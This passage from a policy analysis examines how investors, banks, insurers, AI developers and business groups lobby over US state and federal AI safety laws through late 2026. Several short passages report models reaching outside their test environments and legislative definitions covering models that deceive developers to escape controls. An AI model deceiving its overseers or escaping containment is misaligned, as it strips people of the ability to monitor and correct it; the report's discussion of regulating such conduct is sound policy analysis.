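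The Little Tech argument therefore does not accurately describe SB 53's main requirements. It is stronger against the European law and strongest against Colorado's, which could apply to a small company selling software that screens job applicants. Colorado's law also comes closest to regulating how people use AI, and regulating uses can burden more start-ups than regulating the development of the largest models.

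The firm can reply that legislators can lower a threshold later, and that differing state definitions can create legal costs even for companies that turn out to be exempt. Start-ups also build on other companies' open-weight models, so they would suffer if a law made a large developer stop releasing its models, even if the law placed no duties on start-ups. A duty to report incidents is unlikely to end open releases, but making a developer liable for whatever others do with its model might.

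Andreessen Horowitz also has interests largely unrelated to small companies. It has invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI, and Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008. In a November 2024 policy statement, he, Horowitz and Microsoft's leaders asked for regulation only where its benefits outweigh its costs.

Even an investor in small companies has reason to dislike rules that apply only to big ones. Suppose a fund invests $20 million in each of 50 start-ups. One returns $2 billion, and the other 49 together return $500 million. That one company provides four-fifths of the fund's returns and is also the most likely to outgrow an exemption for small companies. Paperwork would cost a company of that size very little, so the investor probably worries more about lawsuits, delayed releases and stricter laws later.

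Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names Andreessen and Horowitz among the industry's biggest political donors. Venture capital is less united than their prominence can make it look, because a firm's interests depend on which AI companies it has invested in. Menlo Ventures, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic, which has supported some of the safety laws that Andreessen Horowitz opposes.

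### Banks as users of AI

In 2011, long before ChatGPT, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance on any model an American bank uses for decisions such as lending. The regulators expected banks to have each model tested by people who hadn't built it, document its limits, and check its results over time.

It is difficult for a bank to test a language model from an outside supplier, because the bank can't inspect the training data and the supplier may change the model after the test. Under the regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers, the bank is still responsible for services it outsources. A bank could solve this problem by getting more information from AI developers, which would make banks allies of those who want transparency laws. It could also persuade regulators to accept less testing, which would only loosen the rules for banks.

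The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, have mostly argued that banks already answer to federal examiners and don't need another set of AI rules. They particularly object to requirements that differ from state to state. Colorado's 2024 law took the approach they want by treating a bank as compliant if examiners already held it to standards for high-risk AI at least as strict as the law's.

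Banks have also pressed their suppliers directly. In April 2025 JPMorgan Chase's head of information security, Patrick Opet, published an open letter urging software companies to put security ahead of releasing features quickly. The letter covered software in general, but the same concern applies to AI. If a supplier's model gives a bank's customer bad advice, the bank has an interest in making the supplier pay part of the cost. A large bank may be able to negotiate that in a contract, but a small one has less bargaining power and would gain more from a law on suppliers' liability.

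The hacking abilities of the 2026 models gave banks a more urgent reason to care about AI developers. In April Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave early access to a limited group that included JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their systems first. The same month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the threat.

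Early access helps a bank defend itself, so banks with access have reason to support a slow release. Banks without access may think the restriction unfairly favors their competitors. Smaller banks often depend on outside companies for their main software, so they may gain more if those companies get access.

Regulators' concern has since grown. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models were making cyberattacks a greater threat to financial stability. It also cited recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control. Companies and hackers can run open-weight models cheaply and remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. Banks therefore have an interest in restricting the most dangerous open-weight models, while Andreessen Horowitz wants them to remain available. But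 a bank that uses open-weight models to cut costs would have reasons to support either side.

### Insurers' exclusions

Life insurers matter to AI policy mainly as investors. Liability insurers, by contrast, may have to pay when a customer's AI causes harm. Many older policies don't mention AI, so an insurer could be covering a risk it never charged for.

Since 2025 some American insurers have tried to remove that risk. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. It would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many insurers, introduced narrower, optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. AIG also asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions but said in late 2025 that it had no plans to use them.

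Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered cover against poorly performing models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These insurers have to decide which systems are safe enough to cover, and many companies will accept their conditions to get a lower price.

Insurance could act as a private form of regulation. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before it insured them, and it had a financial reason to find the dangerous ones. An AI insurer could require security tests or limits on what an agent may do without human approval, and it could change those conditions faster than a legislature can change a law. This works best if courts hold companies liable for the harm they cause, since a company that will never have to pay has little reason to buy insurance. Insurers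 that want this business therefore have some interest in clear liability rules, which many AI developers oppose.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to insure. Suppose an AI system might cause a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion if it is 1 in 100. Twenty years without a disaster would barely help an insurer choose between these estimates, because the chance of such a period is 98 per cent at the lower risk and 82 per cent at the higher one. AI also changes so quickly that 20-year-old data would be of little use for assessing current systems.

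Many customers may also use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers making no claim in a given year. They can limit their losses by capping the payout on each policy, but a cap weakens their influence over the worst risks. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million accident does.

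This objection is persuasive for catastrophes but weak for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Insurers can collect data on those and adjust their prices. For larger risks, governments usually have to share the cost or set the safety rules themselves. The United States did both for nuclear power. Since 1957 federal law has combined private insurance with a limit on the industry's liability, and a public regulator inspects the plants.

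### Do other businesses defend AI companies?

Pagliari and Young's results suggest that other businesses defend finance partly because of its share of national output. If so, AI companies could gain similar support as they grow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, reports that AI investment already accounted for a substantial share of economic growth by January 2026.

Other companies bear some of the costs of AI's growth. The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators together were borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain. It thinks this investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. Data centres could therefore make a factory owner's loan more expensive, and may already have raised the factory's electricity bill. This could put other businesses at odds with banks over lending to AI,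 which is rare because businesses usually want banks to lend more.

The available cases are mixed. Business groups outside technology joined chipmakers in asking for the semiconductor tax credit, while large industrial electricity users in Ohio opposed hyperscalers over power costs. Neither case shows whether businesses would defend a frontier developer against a safety law. Counting comment letters, as Pagliari and Young did, would be a better test, especially if the count separated letters about rules on using AI from letters about rules on developing it.

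### Does investors' exposure protect the industry?

Governments have reason to worry about a fall in AI shares even if no company threatens them with one. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices later partly recovered. Dayen argues that AI is now so important to the stock market that a change of mood among AI investors could set off a general crash. An official who believed that would hesitate to announce a strict AI law.

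The exposure may also be larger than officials can see. Some suppliers invest in their own customers, as Nvidia agreed to do with Anthropic. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes it hard to judge the real demand for AI. If demand is weaker than it looks, a small shock could cause larger losses than expected.

But the same exposure makes financial regulators more interested in AI companies. In a New York Fed survey in September and October 2026, 20 of 23 market participants named AI among the leading risks to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. The sample is tiny, but Federal Reserve staff have also begun to model how the economy would be affected if AI fell short of expectations. Their findings could lead to stricter rules on lending to data centres, even if governments remain wary of regulating AI models themselves.

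State policy offers some evidence that financial exposure to the AI industry does not prevent regulation. California passed SB 53 even though it depends heavily on income taxes from people who own technology shares. New York, which has the country's largest financial industry, was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres. Both measures were fairly limited, so investors' exposure may still have discouraged stricter ones. Neither case shows how officials would treat a law that threatened a large share of AI companies' revenue.

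Investors' influence could be greatest after a crash. A government that refuses to rescue an AI developer might still rescue banks, insurers or pension savers who had lent to the developer's data centres, and the developer could benefit indirectly. The government could also attach conditions to the rescue, as governments did with banks after 2008.

More people will have a stake in AI if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Both were preparing to do so in September 2026, when they were worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center. Pension and index funds would then buy their shares for millions of savers. Most savers would own only a little of each company, so they would have much less reason than a venture investor to oppose a safety law. But they could still punish a government they blamed for a market crash.

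## Which AI developers support safety law in the United States, and which oppose it?

Of the five largest American developers, Anthropic was the first to back a state safety law, and OpenAI has changed its position the most. Google and Meta opposed the strictest state bill, and Microsoft has said little in public about any of the state bills. All five prefer one national standard to a different law in each state, but they disagree about how strict that standard should be and whether states should be free to act until Congress does.

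| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; drafted a federal bill in 2026 that would override several |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted companies that met federal or European standards to count as compliant | Welcomed the final version | Asked for it in 2025 |
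| Google | Opposed | No prominent position; its trade associations opposed it | No prominent position | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law | An alliance it co-founded objected | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Microsoft | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |

### SB 1047

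SB 1047, written by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage, and the state could have sued if it didn't.

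Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 in July 2024. It objected to creating a state agency for frontier models and to letting the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, dropped the agency and mostly limited penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain.

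OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress should deal with such risks and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta objected too. The bill posed a particular problem for Meta, which let anyone download its models. Wiener had tried to address this by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the new version. But Meta could still have been liable for harm from cheaper modifications, which are the most common kind.

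Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so he faced pressure from within his party as well as from the companies.

### From liability to disclosure

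The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the veto, legislators in several states wrote bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53, also by Wiener, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them liable for a disaster. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before the law passed, so it mainly turned existing promises into legal duties.

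An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Wiener removed the requirement in September 2025. Technology companies had fought audits in other bills as too burdensome, but it isn't clear which company, if any, prompted this change. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days after the requirement was removed.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had agreed to federal testing or signed the European Union's code of practice. The final law met part of this request by letting the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. OpenAI praised that provision after Newsom signed the law.

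New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded to promote open AI development, also objected.

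Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to changes that the technology industry had lobbied for. The changes removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law closely follows SB 53, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law and asked Congress for a national one.

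Illinois then adopted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must undergo an audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state had required such audits.

*Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill was meant to protect a developer from liability for mass deaths or very large financial losses if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Liability could cost a developer far more than a reporting duty. A company with $500 million in revenue could lose twice that in a lawsuit over a $1 billion disaster, compared with a $1 million fine for a missing report. The companies' positions on SB 3444 are therefore a better guide to how they differ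 than their similar statements about the RAISE Act.

### Preemption since 2025

A national law can replace state laws with a new standard, or it can simply stop states from acting. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state laws on frontier models. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. In May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without creating a federal safety standard.

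Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that senators had rewritten the plan so that states wanting money from a federal broadband programme would have to comply. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for the ban. But Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the idea. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency law instead. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

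The next serious attempt combined preemption with federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper, a law firm that lobbies for OpenAI, noted in *US Federal* that the draft would spare generally applicable laws but could override three state laws on frontier developers.

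In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Conservatives also objected, including Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but would mostly have left states to regulate how people use AI.

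The bill also covers a type of safety incident that the June draft omitted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the draft's definition of a safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) includes such deception in the definition if it happens outside a planned test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

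Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

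### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and shown privately to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

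California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the risks that a company must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to set the minimum danger that the government must show before it can stop a release.

The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal court for an order. The court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm from letting the release go ahead. Hashim (2026) reports these details in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

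The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim did say that Anthropic's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

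Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had promoted publicly for months into legal language, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in response that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

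Anthropic had reasons besides cost to want a court involved. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, so it could reasonably fear that officials would use a safety power to punish it. But the court provision would protect a reckless developer as much as an unfairly targeted one, and fear of unfair enforcement doesn't explain why the draft blocked future safety standards.

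Anthropic's proposal for preemption is partly consistent with its earlier opposition to the ten-year ban. The 2025 ban would have left no frontier safety law at all, and Amodei had suggested a national standard as the alternative. Anthropic's position changed more on how much power to leave to states. In 2025 it endorsed a state law, and a year later it proposed to override that law.

### The federal bills in December 2026

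By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable change in what was politically acceptable. The table compares the three bills with the July version of the FRONTIER Act and with Anthropic's draft.

| | Who examines models | Government power to block a model | State frontier laws |
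|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent organisations licensed by the government | Yes | Overrides those on audits, incidents and disclosure |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Independent evaluators, who can certify themselves | Only through a court, for an imminent risk | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
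| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, and models must meet federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |

Trahan released the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. That suggests bipartisan support for AI legislation is hard to maintain, because Obernolte had promoted the July bill partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). He and Trahan were still talking in December.

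On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which includes a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's supposedly voluntary checks on new models already amount to licensing. If so, the act would mainly give developers and the public clearer rules for something the government already does.

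The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities. The center could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and so could in effect ban fully automated research. Most of these provisions would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Celeste Maloy of Utah is its only Republican sponsor.

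OpenAI has taken the clearest position on a federal bill. In September, Lehane said the company supported parts of the July FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work. At the time, the bill would still have overridden state laws, so OpenAI's support may not extend to the revised version. Companies have had little time to respond to the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

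Organisations that promote independent auditing are a newer constituency. Andrew Freedman, who runs one called Fathom, endorsed the July bill and wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. A law that requires audits would bring customers to any company that sells them, so auditors may lobby for regulation. They would also have reason to oppose the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, who would do some of the same work.

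### The accord on "super intelligence"

While Congress debated, the White House offered developers a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, but Microsoft did not sign.

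The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- Developers monitor their models for dangerous abilities and try to stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

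The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside their test environments. It created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

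Companies that had fought SB 1047 signed the accord, as did one that had cautiously supported the bill, so a signature is very weak evidence of what law a company would accept. The accord could still affect later laws. It mentions the possibility of making its measures mandatory, and a White House group has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If a company already pays for an audit, a law requiring one costs it less, and it has more reason to want its rivals to pay for audits too.

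### Why would a developer support a safety law?

A developer might support a safety law because it fears what AI could do, because the law would hurt its rivals more, or because it expects a harsher law otherwise. Although a company can have all three motives at once, and its safety researchers may have different ones from its lobbyists, each motive predicts different behaviour.

A company that is sincerely worried about AI safety should support rules that cost it money, even when no harsher law is likely. The middle of 2025 was a partial test of this, because federal regulation looked unlikely and the House had just voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Anthropic might have faced no rules at all if it had kept quiet, but it opposed the ban and then endorsed SB 53. That is real evidence of concern, although SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. OpenAI had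 asked for relief from state laws that spring.

Public warnings are weaker evidence. According to Reuters, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list serious risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so even a cynical company might have included the warning.

There is less evidence that developers back these laws to hurt their rivals. SB 1047 would have been an effective way to hurt Meta, which released its models' weights, but Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken the bill. SB 53 treats the largest developers much alike. Anthropic's position on chip exports fits this explanation better, because export controls mainly hurt its Chinese competitors.

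OpenAI's record best fits a preference for mild laws over harsh ones. In 2023, when Congress had no serious bill on the subject, OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. It opposed SB 1047 a year later, asked for preemption when a friendlier administration took office, and accepted disclosure laws once the liability provisions had been removed. It endorsed federal audits in September 2026, when the summer's incidents had made stricter laws more likely and Illinois had already decided to require audits. Anthropic's draft also fits this explanation, since Hashim judged that stronger state laws were imminent when the company circulated it.

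However, companies also learned more about the danger from the incidents of 2026. Both a sincerely worried developer and a tactical one would have asked for stricter rules afterward, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell which motive a company had.

A company's private requests are more informative than its public ones because it has less reason to make them look good. The leaked draft is the best example so far, and it is evidence that concern about risk alone doesn't explain Anthropic's lobbying. Company emails released in a lawsuit could provide more evidence, as could a developer's requests for changes to a bill, especially if the changes would raise its rivals' costs without making anyone safer.

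Anthropic's response to the SAFE AI Act will test its concern about safety. Amodei has called for slowing frontier development, and Cimino said in October that such ideas were too new for Anthropic to have worked out how to write them into law. The act now contains a version of them. If Anthropic presses Congress to keep limits on the growth of capabilities, or offers a workable alternative, it would be supporting restrictions on its own business, which is hard to explain as a preference for mild laws. If it praises the aim but lobbies to remove the limits, its concern would look weaker. For OpenAI, the equivalent test is whether it still supports audits if the stricter bills fail.

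The record partly matches what research on trade politics predicts. Developers have fought hardest over details such as audits, fines, liability and who can stop a release. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without gaining much over its American rivals, so a law doesn't have to favour a company to win its support, and it may be enough that the law places little burden on it.

### Do these laws shut out competitors?

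In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Amodei's argument is stronger on SB 53, because the law does exempt smaller companies and Anthropic has little reason to ruin start-ups that pay to use its models.

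The criticism is stronger for companies just above the threshold. If a law required an annual audit that cost $2 million and a compliance team of 20 people who each cost $300,000 a year, a company would spend $8 million a year to comply.

| Annual revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | close to zero | close to zero |
| $501 million | $8 million | 1.6% |
| $50 billion | $8 million | 0.016% |

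These costs are invented, and real ones would rise somewhat with the number of models. But they most burden a growing challenger to the leading developers, not a small start-up. A cost of 1.6 per cent is unlikely to stop such a company, particularly when it spends far more on computing. Legislators could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

The federal proposals would also exempt many small developers. The June draft covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while California and New York put some light duties on frontier developers of any size. The draft's heavier duties started at $500 million in revenue, the same threshold the two states use.

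Requiring a licence could protect the leading companies more than requiring a report or an audit, because a young company would face a delay as well as an expense. If approval takes three months, a large developer can earn money from its existing models in the meantime, but a challenger with one unreleased model may have nothing to sell. The MONITOR Act is therefore more open to Sacks's objection than SB 53, especially if officials interpret "advanced" broadly. Two of the five, OpenAI and Microsoft, publicly called for licensing highly capable models in 2023.

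### The race with China

Companies and politicians often argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI. OpenAI used this argument in its March 2025 request for preemption, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model at a low price. *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that leading American AI companies asked Washington for a free and competitive market in August 2026 and again cited competition with China.

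The argument about competition with China counts against a safety law only if the law slows American developers, the delay helps Chinese developers catch up, and the resulting harm is greater than the harm the law prevents. Most of the state laws don't meet the first condition, because a developer can publish a safety plan or report an incident without delaying the training of its next model. The argument is stronger against a licensing system with long delays, and strongest against limits on the growth of capabilities, which are meant to slow developers down.

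The Trump administration has also been inconsistent about the AI race with China. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of H200 chips to China, and three days later he signed his order against state AI laws in the name of American dominance in AI. Selling China large numbers of AI chips would probably narrow the American lead more than requiring developers to report safety incidents would.

Supporters of regulation also invoke the race with China. If a Chinese group steals an American model, China benefits from research that cost billions of dollars, so security requirements can protect the American lead. The July FRONTIER Act counted theft of model weights or any unauthorised access to them as a safety incident that developers had to report. Developers may still prefer to choose their own precautions, but it is hard for them to argue that better security helps China.

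Amodei argues more broadly that a lead over China is valuable partly because American developers can use some of it for safety. If they were six months ahead, they could take two more months to test a dangerous model and still be four months ahead. Export controls would keep the lead large, so safety regulation would be less likely to eliminate it. This argument also suits Anthropic's business, though that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound. Applying it requires knowing the size of the lead. If China were only a few weeks behind, the United States would need an agreement with China before it could delay by two months without losing its lead.

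## What do manufacturers and other firms that use AI want from regulation?

Businesses that use AI mostly want one light national standard, with any new rules written for particular uses of AI. Such rules put most of the duties on the business using the AI (the deployer), which often can't see how its supplier built or tested the model. Deployers therefore have reason to want developers to test and document their models, and to pay when the models fail. Deployers' associations have asked for some of this, but usually as voluntary good practice.

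### Who pays for a faulty hiring system?

A developer chooses the training data and can test a system before selling it, while the deployer chooses the task and decides whether staff check the results. Developers tend to argue that the deployer makes the decision and should answer for it. For example, BSA (2024), an association of business software companies, proposed that Colorado's AI law define a "consequential decision" as one "made by a deployer".

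Suppose a retailer uses a supplier's software to rank job applicants, and the software unlawfully marks down older people. A court awards 100 rejected applicants $40,000 each, or $4 million in total. It finds the developer 70 per cent at fault because it never tested the software on older applicants, and the retailer 30 per cent at fault because it ignored an instruction to have staff review rejections. The last two columns show what happens if the developer has only $500,000.

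| Who is liable | Retailer pays | Developer pays | Retailer pays if developer has $0.5 million | Applicants then receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer alone | $4 million | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Developer alone | $0 | $4 million | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Each for its share of the fault | $1.2 million | $2.8 million | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
| Both, jointly and severally | $1.2 million | $2.8 million | $3.5 million | $4 million |

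Under joint and several liability, the applicants can collect the whole sum from either company, which can then try to recover the other's share. This protects the applicants but leaves the richer company to cover a bankrupt partner's share. A large developer with thousands of small customers faces the greatest risk. A large retailer that buys AI from a start-up faces a similar one, so big developers and big users of AI may both oppose the rule.

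The choice also affects who takes precautions. If the retailer alone pays, the developer has little reason to spend $300,000 on a test that would have found the defect, unless customers insist on one. If the developer alone pays, the retailer has little reason to make its staff check rejections. Splitting the cost according to fault gives both a reason to be careful, but the court then has to work out what each did wrong.

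Existing law can apply to some suppliers. In a lawsuit over Workday's applicant-screening software, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that discrimination claims against the company could go ahead on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software.

### What the associations ask for

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) represents U.S. manufacturers of all sizes. In *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, NAM's policy chief, Crain (2025), asked the White House to have regulators check whether existing rules already cover a use of AI before writing new ones. Crain also asked that any new rule apply to a specific use, because one model can serve many purposes with very different risks.

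Crain acknowledged that this approach shifts more of the burden to companies that deploy AI, and wrote that these companies have a "critical need for visibility" into how suppliers develop and train their systems. A car-parts maker, for instance, may be unable to work out why its inspection cameras miss cracked brake parts if it doesn't know what images the supplier used to train the system.

Crain wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop best practices with industry, but he didn't ask for a law that would make suppliers share this information. He also wanted companies to assess their own compliance, with outside audits only in exceptional cases. That would save manufacturers money, but they could also miss information they need, because their suppliers would rarely be audited.

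The manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agree with the large developers on preemption. The National Association of Manufacturers supported President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and welcomed the legislative framework that the White House proposed in March 2026, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also praised. The framework would have Congress override state laws on developers' liability and shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). That could leave an injured person able to sue only the firm that deployed the AI, a problem that neither association mentioned in its statement.

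The Chamber makes an exception for insurance, which it wants the states to keep regulating. In a letter to the White House science office, the Chamber's Richards (2025) also proposed that discrimination claims about AI require proof of intent. In the hiring example, the applicants might then get nothing from either company, because nobody meant to mark down older people. Richards argued, correctly, that statistical differences between groups can have harmless causes. But an untested system can also reject thousands of people unfairly without anyone intending it, and an intent requirement would protect the companies then too.

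Hospitals have focused on avoiding a second set of rules. The Colorado Hospital Association supported the state's 2026 AI bill and argued that health care is already highly regulated, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The association also favoured extra safeguards where no Colorado-based provider oversees the AI tool.

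Hospitals got most of what they wanted in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law from most of its duties, except in decisions about employment. Health-care providers qualify only if they operate from within Colorado, and they must still give patients a general notice about advanced technologies and explain AI's role in decisions about financial assistance. The law also accommodates insurers and lenders that already follow similar rules, and each exemption leaves fewer large deployers with a reason to oppose it.

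### Colorado's AI law

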